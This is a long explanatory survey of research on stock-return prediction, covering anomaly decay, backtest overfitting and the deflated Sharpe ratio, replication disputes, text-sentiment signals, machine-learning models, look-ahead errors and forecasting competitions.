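The average predictor returned 0.582% a month in the original data. The estimate of β₁ was −0.150%, a fall of 26%, and β₂ was −0.337%, a fall of 58%. (The simple averages for the two later periods, 0.402% and 0.264%, imply falls of 31% and 55%, because they cover different mixes of predictors and months.)

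Some traders had probably heard of the research before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting can explain and the remaining 32 percentage points as the least that publication can explain. Early readers probably had little effect on this split, because the average paper appeared online only about a year before its publication date, and few traders could have read it during most of the 56 months.

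Other evidence suggests that traders were learning from the journals. After publication, trading increased in the stocks a predictor picked, and short sellers targeted the ones it ranked worst. Returns fell less for strategies that relied on stocks that were hard or risky to trade.

Predictors that nobody published also faded. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them. For each of some 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios that had also looked significant in the years the original study covered. After those years, the published predictors kept an average of 53% of their original return, and the selected ratios kept 51%.

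This result weakens the case that publication caused the decline. Trading became cheaper and faster for everyone in the early 2000s, and returns on the strongest kinds of ratio barely declined from 1981 to 2004 but then fell by more than half. Published research could still have contributed, because many of the mined ratios resembled published predictors, and traders who copied a published predictor would have reduced the returns on similar ratios.

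The original papers attributed only 18% of the published predictors to risk. In the same comparison, these did slightly worse than their data-mined counterparts, although in theory they should have lasted best. Either the researchers mistook mispricing for risk, or the rewards for those risks shrank.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study by the French fund manager CFM, reports that the fall in a predictor's Sharpe ratio was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. More overfitting and quicker copying could both explain this trend.

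### Why the replications disagree

Economists usually call a predictor significant if its *t-statistic*, the average return divided by its standard error, is above about 2. For a trading strategy, the t-statistic is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over 25 years gives a t-statistic of 2. If researchers test 300 useless predictors, about 15 will pass by luck. Requiring a t-statistic above 3 reduces that to about one.

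Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, recommended requiring a t-statistic of at least 3 for new discoveries because so many people had searched the same data. They also concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics were "likely false". The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose every published predictor were real, with a true average return 2.5 standard errors above zero. Because of noise, only 31% of them would reach that threshold. The other 69% would be real but unproven. The paper's own estimates are consistent with at most about 35% of the published predictors being false.

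Other teams rebuilt the predictors from raw data and reached strikingly different results.

| Team | Test | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) | Returns with large companies weighted more heavily, t-statistic of at least 1.96 | 35% of 452 |
| The same | The same, t-statistic of at least 2.78 | 18% of 452 |
| Chen and Zimmermann (2022) | Methods close to the original paper's, for predictors that were clearly significant there | 98% of 161 |
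| Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) | Alpha relative to the stock market | about 82% of US predictors |

Much of the gap comes from how the teams treated tiny companies, which account for about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of the market's value. Many original studies put equal money into every stock, so these companies dominated their results. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou and colleagues weighted stocks by size and defined their groups using only companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which tend to be larger. When they instead used equal weights and restored the tiny companies' influence, the failure rate in the original sample periods dropped from 65% to 43%.

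The results also depend on the list of predictors. Hou and colleagues counted the same variable several times if it could be traded over different holding periods, and included variables that the original authors had not shown to predict returns on their own. Almost a quarter of their list concerned trading frictions, such as how easily a stock can be bought and sold, and 96% of those predictors failed. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann asked the narrower question of whether the original researchers had reported their results correctly.

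Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen judged each strategy by its alpha, the return above what a risk model predicts, instead of its raw return. Using alpha favours strategies that tend to lose money when the market rises. If the model predicts that such a strategy will lose 3% a year and it earns 1%, its alpha is 4%. They also estimated all the predictors jointly, using data from 93 countries. The evidence for a predictor was stronger if it worked abroad or resembled others that worked, and an isolated success counted for less.

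A different risk model can have the opposite effect. In a 2017 draft, Hou and colleagues found that 161 of 447 predictors had significant returns, but their model, which includes risks besides market risk, explained the returns of 115 of those.

So most of the original researchers seem to have calculated their results correctly, and many of the patterns were real. But a fund with billions of dollars cannot put equal amounts into thousands of tiny companies, so the 35% is more relevant to it than the 98%. The returns behind the 35% are also before trading costs, so the fund would earn less than those returns.

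### The best of a thousand backtests

Anyone with a computer can test far more strategies than the academics did. If 1,000 independent strategies have no predictive power and each has five years of data, the standard error of each annualized Sharpe ratio is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy will show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 0.45 = 1.45, nearly four times the long-run ratio for US stocks.

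| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | 10 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.86 |

If every pair of the 1,000 has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best ratio over five years falls to about 1.0.

In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado turned this arithmetic into a correction called the *deflated Sharpe ratio*. It starts with SR₀, the ratio that the best of N strategies would be expected to show without any skill:

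SR₀ = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability and e is 2.718. The corrected score is then

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. Skewness is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is above 3 if extreme returns are more common than under a bell curve. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a high Sharpe ratio less convincing, because a fund that earns small, steady profits and occasionally loses heavily can have a high ratio until its first heavy loss.

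Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of daily data. If it had been the only strategy tried, luck would produce a result this good about once in 250,000 times. After the correction for the number of strategies tried, its score is 0.89, below the usual standard of 0.95. If the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the score drops to 0.85.

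Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, used the method to check their own earlier claim that adding a simulated quantum circuit to a stock-picking model gave it a Sharpe ratio of 0.54, 72% above the best conventional model. The original test covered only 22 trading days, over which an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.4. Over 241 days the result was no longer significant. Part of the original advantage came from a coding error that adjusted share prices for stock splits in the wrong direction and created false price jumps. In their new tests on 500 days, the best model had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.17.

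The correction works only if the researcher knows how many strategies were tried. White's Reality Check has the same weakness, and Nikolopoulos notes that in machine learning the strategies may be impossible to count, because the software adjusts its own settings thousands of times. Like Leinweber, he proposes running the entire procedure on artificial data to see whether it still shows profits.

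### 888 strategies on Quantopian

Researchers rarely see the strategies that people tried and abandoned. Quantopian, an online platform in Boston where anyone could write and test trading programs, had records of the programs and the number of backtests. In 2016 its data scientist Thomas Wiecki and three colleagues compared how 888 strategies written by users performed in backtests with how they performed over at least six months after they were finished.

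The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. But the later test lasted only six months, and an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew the true ratios could explain only 11% of the variation in later results. A five-year backtest without overfitting could explain about 6%.

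The number of backtests gave better evidence of overfitting: the more often users had tested a strategy, the further its later results fell short. Volatility, the largest past loss and whether the strategy hedged against market moves predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation in results among strategies not used to train it. Some of this success may have been specific to that period, because all the strategies faced much the same market and hedging may have happened to work well then. Quantopian ran a fund using its users' strategies, but returns were poor and the company closed in 2020.

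### Counting words

Some researchers looked for predictors outside prices and accounts. In 2007 the economist Paul Tetlock measured the mood of a daily market column in *The Wall Street Journal* from 1984 to 1999. A program counted how many of the column's words fell into each of 77 categories in a Harvard psychological dictionary. Tetlock combined the categories into a single measure of pessimism, which mostly reflected negative and weak words.

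When the column's pessimism was one standard deviation above normal, the Dow Jones average returned about 0.08% less the next day, then recovered most of the loss within a week. The recovery suggests that the column influenced or reflected investors' mood but contained little news about companies. A trader using the pattern would have had to trade nearly every day, so even a cost of a few hundredths of a percent per trade would have taken much of the profit.

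Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald showed in 2011 that the Harvard dictionary was badly suited to finance. They studied US companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-quarters of the words the dictionary counted as negative were not negative in context. *Tax*, *cost* and *liability* appear in every company's accounts, and *cancer* may only mean that a company makes drugs. Their own list of words that usually signal bad news in a financial report, such as *restated* and *litigation*, became a standard tool.

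Companies that used more of these words had lower returns in the few days after filing the report. This shows that the list captured something investors cared about, but it is weaker evidence that the list could forecast returns, because the price was reacting to the same document the program analyzed.

### Twitter and Google

The best-known claim from this period is the title of a 2011 paper, *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*. Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiao-Jun Zeng collected nearly 10 million tweets from 2008 and used word lists to score the public's mood each day in seven ways, including how calm and how happy people were. Only calm was consistently linked to changes in the Dow a few days later. They then trained a small neural network on past prices and the calm scores, and it predicted the direction of the Dow correctly 86.7% of the time.

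The test covered 15 trading days in December 2008. The network that used Twitter data was right on 13 of them, and a network that used only past prices was right on 11, so the evidence for Twitter's value as a forecaster was a difference of two days. A method with the simpler network's accuracy would get at least 13 right about one time in five. The researchers had also tried eight combinations of inputs, which made a high score by chance more likely.

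A London firm, Derwent Capital Markets, nevertheless started a fund based on the idea in July 2011, with about $40 million. It reported a gain of 1.86% in its first month, when the US market fell, but closed soon afterwards. One good month, like 15 good days, is too little evidence that the signal worked, and the closure doesn't prove that it failed. In 2017 Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav tried to replicate the paper. The original mood-scoring software was not public, so they built their own version of the calm measure, and found that it did not reliably predict the Dow.

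Forecasts based on Google searches led to a similar dispute. In 2013 Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and Eugene Stanley tested 98 search terms with a simple rule that sold the Dow for a week if searches for a term had risen and bought it if they had fallen. The best term, *debt*, would have gained 326% from 2004 to 2011, ignoring trading costs. That is a yearly Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.2, while the best of 98 useless terms would be expected to reach about 0.95 by chance. Damien Challet and Ahmed Bel Hadj Ayed repeated the test with other words and found that finance terms did no better than the names of illnesses, classic cars and arcade games. They did find profitable strategies using other terms and assets, although they had to search further to find them.

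## 2018 to 2026: trees and deep networks applied to stock returns

Economists had tested most published predictors one at a time. Ordinary regressions that combined many of them had forecast poorly, as Welch and Goyal found for the market as a whole. By the late 2010s, researchers were turning to decision trees and neural networks, which can use hundreds of inputs while limiting overfitting.

### How trees and networks use company data

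The training data is a table with one row for each company in each month. All but the last column hold *characteristics*, such as the company's size and its return last month. The last column holds the company's return over the following month, which the model learns to predict.

Suppose small companies tend to rebound after a bad month and fall back after a good one, while large companies do neither.

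| Company | Last month | Next month's return | Best linear forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Fell | 3% | 2% |
| Small | Rose | −1% | 0% |
| Large | Fell | 1% | 2% |
| Large | Rose | 1% | 0% |

The linear model is wrong by one percentage point in every row because it has to apply the same rebound to companies of every size. When an effect depends on a second variable, economists call it an *interaction*.

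Boosted trees can learn this pattern. Khandani and colleagues' version, for credit cards, gave more weight to misclassified customers, but for returns each new tree is usually trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. The forecast starts at the average return of 1%, so the errors are 2%, −2%, 0% and 0%. A tree that splits first on last month's return and then on size can match these exactly. To avoid fitting noise, the algorithm adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction. If the fraction is 10%, the forecast for the small company that fell goes from 1% to 1.2%. The next tree is trained on the remaining error of 1.8%, and after ten trees the forecast is 2.3%.

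A network can do the same with two hidden units. Let s be 1 for a small company and −1 for a large one, and m be 1 if the shares rose last month and −1 if they fell. Then set

h₁ = max(0, s − m − 1), h₂ = max(0, s + m − 1), forecast = 1% + 2% × h₁ − 2% × h₂

The first unit equals 1 only for small companies that fell, and the second equals 1 only for small companies that rose. Most modern networks use max(0, z) instead of the S-shaped function of the 1990s, which slows learning because it flattens at high values. They also stack hidden units in layers, and each layer takes the previous one's outputs as its inputs.

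### Gu, Kelly and Xiu's comparison

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), published in a leading finance journal in 2020, is the best-known comparison of these methods. It covers nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. The models had 920 inputs: 94 stock characteristics, each of those characteristics multiplied by eight measures of the economy and the market so that its effect could change over time, and 74 industry labels.

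They refitted each model once a year. They estimated the model's coefficients from the training data and used a later validation period to choose settings such as the number of trees.

| Year to forecast | Training data | Validation data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | 1957–1974 | 1975–1986 |
| 1988 | 1957–1975 | 1976–1987 |
| … | … | … |
| 2016 | 1957–2003 | 2004–2015 |

The next table gives monthly out-of-sample R² for the 30 test years, measured against a forecast of zero. Using each stock's historical average as the benchmark instead would have raised every score by about three percentage points, because a single stock's average is so noisy.

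| Method | All stocks | 1,000 largest companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression, all inputs | −3.46% | −11.28% |
| Regression on size, book-to-market ratio and past-year return | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks or drops weak inputs) | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% |
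| Network with three hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% |
| Network with five hidden layers | 0.36% | 0.64% |

Trees and networks scored about twice as well as the best simple regression. Gu and colleagues attributed this to interactions like the one above. The most useful inputs were recent price movements, followed by measures of how easily a stock trades and how volatile it is.

Networks with three layers did best, though only slightly. Networks with dozens of layers had long outperformed shallow ones in image recognition, but photographs contain very little noise. Stock returns are almost all noise, and because stocks move together, several million rows from only 720 months hold less information than the same number of independent observations would. Even the three-layer network, with just 56 hidden units, had about 30,000 weights to estimate. To limit overfitting, Gu and colleagues penalized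 large weights, stopped training once validation errors began to rise, and averaged ten networks that started from different random weights.

To test the forecasts, they formed portfolios each month by buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorting the tenth with the lowest. Weighted by company size, the best network's portfolio earned 2.26% a month, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35. With equal weights, its Sharpe ratio was 2.45. The corresponding ratios for the regression on three characteristics were 0.61 and 0.83. These figures ignore trading costs.

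### Tiny companies and hindsight

The gap between 1.35 and 2.45 suggests that small companies contributed a lot of the profit, as they had for many individual predictors. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker tested this in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023). Excluding the smallest companies, companies without a credit rating, or recently downgraded companies considerably reduced profits from several deep-learning strategies. Profits were also higher in volatile markets, when trading on mispriced shares is riskiest. But some profits remained, including in recent years and on the shares the models chose to buy, which investors can trade without borrowing shares.

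This may seem inconsistent with the R² table, where the networks scored better on the largest companies than on all stocks. Part of the explanation is that R² is measured against a forecast of zero. If large companies' shares return an average of 0.7% a month above cash with a standard deviation of 12%, predicting 0.7% for every share in every month would give an R² of about 0.34%, even though identical forecasts can't show which shares to buy and which to short.

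Hindsight is another problem. Systematically Biased's *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* points out that the 94 characteristics came from a list researchers compiled decades after the test began in 1987. An investor in 1987 could not have known that academics would later find those variables useful.

Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz measured these effects in a 2025 paper that the same article describes. They compared a linear model with a three-layer network, and a handful of famous characteristics with the full list of 94. They made the test more realistic by removing tiny companies, adding each characteristic only after it was publicly known, and subtracting trading costs. The network's return with all 94 characteristics fell from 3.63% a month to 0.79%. With only the famous characteristics, the linear model lost 0.07% a month and the network earned 0.14%,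 a difference that was not statistically significant.

Under realistic conditions, adding information helped more than using a more flexible model. The network still had some advantage with the full list, but the evidence for it was weak, and the advantage shrank further when Esakia and Goltz ruled out short sales.

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, removed hindsight in another way, by generating thousands of signals mechanically from company accounts and using models to sort through them year by year. The resulting strategies made statistically significant profits, but considerably smaller ones than strategies using signals that academics had already selected. Some of the apparent performance of earlier models therefore came from the people who chose the inputs.

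Kristian-Alexander Janisch, Johannes Dreyer and colleagues extended several earlier studies through 2023 and found that the gains from elastic nets and neural networks weakened, especially after 2020, according to CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction* (2026). Even before costs, the gains were concentrated in small stocks that are hard to trade.

### Training on profit after costs

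The best network's portfolio turned over more than 100% of its holdings a month, according to *Systematically Biased*. Subtracting trading costs afterwards gives a fairer estimate of profit, but the model has still learned the wrong task. Suppose one signal predicts an extra return of 1% next month and nothing after that, while another predicts 0.3% a month for a year. Buying and later selling costs a small fund 0.4% and a large fund 1.2%, because the large fund's orders move prices more.

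| | Profit over a year, small fund | Profit over a year, large fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief signal, traded monthly | 12 × (1% − 0.4%) = 7.2% | 12 × (1% − 1.2%) = −2.4% |
| Lasting signal, traded once | 3.6% − 0.4% = 3.2% | 3.6% − 1.2% = 2.4% |

A model that minimizes errors in next month's forecast will favour the brief signal for both funds. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Lasse Pedersen proposed an alternative in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (2026). Their model skips the return forecast and learns how much of each stock to hold, choosing its coefficients to maximize

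average return − trading costs − γ/2 × variance

where γ is the investor's dislike of risk, as in Campbell and Thompson's formula. The holdings then depend on how much money the investor has. As Zhu and Cai summarize the results, standard forecasting models relied on short-lived opportunities that could absorb little money and did poorly after costs, while the cost-aware model earned more for the same risk. The trading costs were simulated, so the result depends on how well the cost formula describes a large fund's real orders.

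### A sealed test on 2023 to 2025

A stricter check is to fix the entire system before looking at the final test data. Sarkar (2026), in *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?*, developed a system for S&P 500 shares on data from 2016 to 2022, wrote down the final version and its hypotheses, and only then ran it on data from 2023 to 2025. The system averaged the stock rankings from boosted trees, a ridge regression (which shrinks its coefficients towards zero), a small neural network and two rules that bet on price reversals.

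The table shows the *rank correlation* (the correlation between the predicted and actual order of stock returns) and the Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.05% per trade.

| Horizon | Sharpe ratio, 2016–2022 | Sharpe ratio, 2023–2025 | Rank correlation, 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 days (main test) | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| 5 days (secondary test) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.0172 |

The main test failed, although the 21-day horizon had looked clearly better during development. Sarkar noted that a few large technology companies led the market in 2023 and 2024, and the boosted trees' rankings at that horizon were slightly worse than random. The five-day result held up, but it was one of several secondary tests. A Sharpe ratio measured over three years has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so neither result is much evidence of how the system would perform in future. The sample also left out companies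 that had dropped out of the index by 2026, which may have inflated every model's results.

Sarkar had started with a more elaborate design, a *transformer* (the kind of network behind language models) with added parts meant to recognize different market conditions. Removing those parts did not meaningfully change its forecasts. On the development data, the transformers were less reliable than boosted trees or ridge regression. Six methods that learned how to combine the models failed to beat a simple average.

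### Recurrent networks and daily trading

Kuan and Liu's recurrent networks of the 1990s had trouble remembering events from more than a few days back. The *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with a memory that it changes gradually:

memory(today) = f × memory(yesterday) + i × new information

The network learns to set f and i between 0 and 1 based on its input data. If f stays at 0.95, 36% of an event's effect on the memory remains after 20 days. If f drops to 0, the memory immediately loses all earlier information.

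In a 2018 study, Thomas Fischer and Christopher Krauss used LSTMs to trade S&P 500 stocks. For each stock, the network took the last 240 daily returns and estimated the chance that the stock would beat the median stock the next day. They ran a walk-forward test through 2015, with about three years of training data for each year of trading. Each day they bought the ten stocks with the highest estimates and shorted the ten with the lowest. The strategy earned 0.46% a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.8.

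They assumed that each trade cost 0.05%. Replacing every position daily means selling and buying on both the long and short sides, which costs 0.2% a day and leaves a daily return of 0.26%. Most of the profit came before 2010, and after that the strategy roughly broke even.

An earlier study by Krauss, Xuan Anh Do and Nicolas Huck found similar results with other methods. According to *Deep learning and stock trading* (University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, 2017), their deep networks, boosted trees and random forests returned more than 30% a year after 2000 and even more in the 1990s, but returns fell in the final years and were sometimes negative. Krauss suggested that other traders had started using AI. He acknowledged that the highest returns came from a time before these methods existed, so no investor could have earned them.

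Competition from simpler programs is at least as good an explanation. The LSTM tended to pick volatile stocks that had just risen or fallen sharply, and its trades made money if those moves reversed. Fischer and Krauss wrote a simple rule to imitate this, and the rule earned 0.23% a day before costs, half the LSTM's return. Khandani and Lo had simulated a similar strategy without machine learning, and its profits had almost disappeared by 2007.

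Trading costs in the 1990s were probably also higher than the study assumed. Until 1997 most US shares traded in eighths of a dollar, so the gap between the buying and selling prices of a $40 share was usually at least 12.5 cents, or 0.31%. Half of that gap on each trade is about 0.16%, three times the assumed cost and enough to eliminate the average daily profit.

An LSTM needs to be trained on many stocks. Sarkar also trained one on Apple shares alone, and its R² was −41%, measured against a forecast that always used the average return in the training data.

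### Predicting the next few seconds

Prices are much easier to predict over a few seconds. Exchanges keep an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Suppose traders are offering to buy 900 shares at $50.00 and to sell 100 at $50.01. Buying 100 shares would use up the offers at $50.01 and push the price up, while pushing it down would take selling 900, so the next price change is more likely to be up.

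Justin Sirignano and Rama Cont trained LSTMs on the order books of about 1,000 US stocks in *Universal Features of Price Formation in Financial Markets* (2019). A single network trained on data pooled across stocks predicted the direction of the next price change better than separate networks for each stock, and it also worked on stocks outside its training data. The order book seems to affect prices in a similar way for most companies, so a network can learn the pattern from far more examples than monthly data provides.

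In a 2022 study, Yacine Aït-Sahalia, Jianqing Fan and two colleagues predicted the returns of large US companies over the next five seconds with an out-of-sample R² of about 10%, and got the direction right about 64% of the time. An R² of 10% would be a sign of an error in a forecast of monthly stock-market returns, but it is plausible over five seconds because a forecast made from the current order book goes out of date almost immediately, and only traders with very fast connections can compete to use it.

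The forecasts are also worth little on each trade. A $100 share with a daily volatility of 1.5% has a volatility of about 0.022% over five seconds. With an R² of 10%, a typical forecast is a move of about 0.007%, or 0.7 cents. A trader who buys at the asking price and sells at the bid price pays a spread of at least one cent. But a market maker can benefit from the forecast without any extra trading, by withdrawing an offer to sell when the forecast is for a rise, before someone accepts it.

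### Profits from misdated data

One of the most striking results for machine learning in these years turned out to rest on a look-ahead error. van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, used random forests to predict companies' earnings from their accounts, economic data and the forecasts of professional analysts. They then measured

analysts' bias = analysts' earnings forecast − random forest's earnings forecast

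If analysts expected earnings of $2.00 a share and the random forest predicted $1.80, the analysts were 20 cents too optimistic. Investors who trusted the analysts would be disappointed later, so the strategy shorted companies with overoptimistic forecasts and bought those with the most pessimistic ones.

The strategy seemed to work extremely well, earning an alpha of 1.54% a month, or more than 18% a year, with a t-statistic of 5.84. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also reported that nonlinear models were essential, since linear forecasts would have cost investors at least 0.46% a month after the 2000s. Aware of the risk of hindsight, they wrote that their random forest did not "incur any data leakage" because it used a broad set of inputs at each date, whereas earlier researchers had picked their inputs after seeing which ones worked.

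In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) traced the original paper's alpha to look-ahead error. The alpha disappeared when they removed the error, and other machine-learning models did not restore it. Linear models forecast earnings just as accurately as the random forest and produced higher trading profits. According to Zhu and Cai, *The Review of Financial Studies*, which had published both papers, issued an expression of concern about the original in 2026. Journals use such a notice to warn readers of serious doubts about a paper without retracting it.

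Misdated earnings data can make a backtest show a false profit, as in this invented example. In March, analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share. A model using only the information available in March predicts $1.95, which is too close to the analysts' forecast to justify a trade. If the database wrongly dates a figure from the company's May report to March, the model predicts $1.75. The backtest then shorts the shares in March and records a profit when the company reports bad earnings in May and the shares fall.

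Statistical significance doesn't rule out the use of future information in a backtest. Harvey and colleagues' stricter threshold, a t-statistic of 3, and the deflated Sharpe ratio both correct for luck, but profits from future information recur consistently in the backtest. A flexible model may also exploit this information more easily than a linear one, in which case part of its advantage comes from the error.

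Similar errors have affected other studies. Bianchi, Buchner and colleagues (2021) corrected their paper *Bond Risk Premiums with Machine Learning* after finding that it had used information from after the forecast date. Their neural networks' R² fell, but the networks could still predict bond returns. A 2023 study claimed that machine learning could pick mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. According to Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, other researchers found that a coding error had given the algorithms access to future information.

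The same mistake can occur without machine learning. A well-known 2019 paper on corporate bonds was retracted by its authors in 2023, after other researchers discovered that much of its data listed next month's returns as this month's. Systematically Biased's *Pockets of Replicability (Post #6)* notes that the critics could find the error because the original team had published its data.

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much such mistakes matter. They start with a backtest that trades at the next day's opening price, after all the information it uses is available. Then they change one timing rule at a time, keeping the model, stocks and trading costs the same, so any increase in profit must come from that change.

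### More parameters than observations

Gu and colleagues had millions of rows of data to fit their 30,000 weights, but Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou used as few as 12 months of training data for models with up to 12,000 inputs in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). They forecast the monthly return of the US stock market and argued that the largest models were the best.

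They made the 12,000 inputs from 15 standard predictors, most of them from Welch and Goyal's list. Each new input multiplies the 15 predictors by random numbers, adds up the results, and takes the sine or cosine of the total. Together these inputs can approximate almost any relationship between the predictors and returns. A ridge regression then chooses the coefficients that minimize

average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

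where a larger z shrinks the coefficients more.

With more than 12 coefficients, there are many ways to fit 12 returns exactly, and even a tiny z selects the fit with the smallest coefficients. This makes the model's forecasts cautious when conditions look unfamiliar. The usual reasoning, that the method should fail completely because 12 coefficients are already enough for an exact fit, leaves out this effect. For example, if the only past month had a return of 2%, and all 100 inputs were 1 that month, the smallest coefficients that fit are 0.02% each. If 75 of the inputs are 1 in a new month and 25 are −1, the forecast is 0.02% × (75 − 25) = 1%. If the inputs are evenly split, the forecast is zero.

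A model's errors on new data are worst when it has about as many coefficients as observations, because only one set of coefficients then fits the data exactly, and those coefficients may be extreme. Adding more inputs makes other exact fits possible, including ones with less extreme coefficients, and the errors fall again. Statisticians call this *double descent*.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that a small model misses most of the true relationship, while a large one can capture more of it and shrinkage limits the noise. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a larger model with the right amount of shrinkage forecasts better. In US data since the 1920s, trading on the large models' forecasts was profitable, and the trading strategies reduced their stock holdings before 14 of 15 recessions. Some of the profitable models had negative R². This is possible because R² penalizes forecasts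 that are too large, whereas multiplying every forecast by ten doesn't change a strategy's Sharpe ratio.

Stefan Nagel offered a different explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). With so many inputs, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the returns in the training data, with more weight on months when the predictors looked like they do now. With heavy shrinkage, roughly,

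forecast ∝ sum of (similarity of past month × return that followed it)

Predictors such as interest rates and dividend ratios change slowly, so in a 12-month window the months most similar to the present are usually the latest ones. Suppose the last three months have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the returns that followed were 2%, 1% and −1%. Weighting each return by its similarity and adding the results gives 1.8% + 0.6% − 0.3% = 2.1%, so the model buys stocks because they have recently risen. If the predictors had been more volatile and every similarity were a third as large, the sum would be 0.7% and the model would buy a third as much.

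On this account, the model follows momentum and takes smaller positions in volatile times, whatever data it is trained on. The strategy made money because momentum happened to work in the US market. Nagel tested this with artificial data in which rising prices tended to fall back. The model still followed momentum and lost money.

Daniel Buncic argued in another 2025 paper that large models' advantage came from unusual design choices. One was leaving out the *intercept*, the constant that lets a regression forecast the average return when the predictors contain no information. Another was how the original study combined forecasts from different sets of random inputs. When Buncic changed these choices, simpler models did better.

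In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) explained the effect of the missing intercept. The sine inputs average about zero, but the cosine inputs average more than zero, so a model without an intercept can use them in place of one. Much of its forecast is then the average return over the training window. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each input's average, the forecasting power disappeared.

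They also found double descent in the stock-market data, where errors fell as the models grew beyond the number of observations. But even the largest models did no better than the historical average, and a ridge regression with very heavy shrinkage reproduced that average. They proved that if the predictors are useless, the best amount of shrinkage is infinite, which leaves only the average. The proof assumes the noise is equally volatile every month, which is not true of stock returns. Finally, in a check similar to the one Leinweber had recommended in the 1990s, models trained on the real predictors did not significantly beat models trained on randomly reshuffled ones.

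Guo and colleagues also measure a model's complexity by its *effective degrees of freedom*, or how closely its forecasts can follow the training data, instead of counting its parameters. A model with 1,000 inputs and extremely heavy shrinkage has about one effective degree of freedom, so it is simpler than an unshrunk regression on 15 inputs, which has 16.

Nagel's explanation and Guo and colleagues' are similar, because with a 12-month training window the historical average is the market's return over the past year divided by 12, a common measure of momentum. The critics explain the market-timing profits better, but Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's theory may still be correct. It concerns cases where there is a real and complicated relationship to learn, and the critics' results suggest only that these 15 predictors don't have one with the return of the whole market.

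Individual stocks are a more promising place to look for such a relationship. Timmermann and Vulicevic studied large families of neural networks and found that Sharpe ratios rose with computing power before levelling off at about 1.4 to 1.5, according to QuantSeeker's *Weekly Research Recap*. A 25% advantage in computing power historically raised the Sharpe ratio by roughly 10%, but the benefit shrank as markets became more sophisticated. The limit depended on the information the networks received, so making a network larger beyond that point would not help without better data.

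## 2017 to 2026: forecasting competitions and live funds

Almost all of these studies tested models on returns that already existed, so researchers could learn which choices would have worked. Forecasting competitions and funds that trade real money remove most of that advantage. A live record also includes the prices a trader got, whereas a simulation uses assumed prices. Zhu and Cai found few audited live records.

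### The Makridakis competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis published the first of his open contests, the M competitions, in 1982. In most of them, the organizers release the early part of many data series and hold back the rest. Anyone can enter with any method, and the organizers score every entry and some simple benchmarks by the same formula. According to INSEAD Knowledge, simple methods did well in the first three competitions.

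| | M4 | M5 | M6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2018 | 2020 | 2022–2023 |
| Task | 100,000 series from business, economics, finance and other fields | Walmart's daily sales over 28 days | Four-week returns of 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds |
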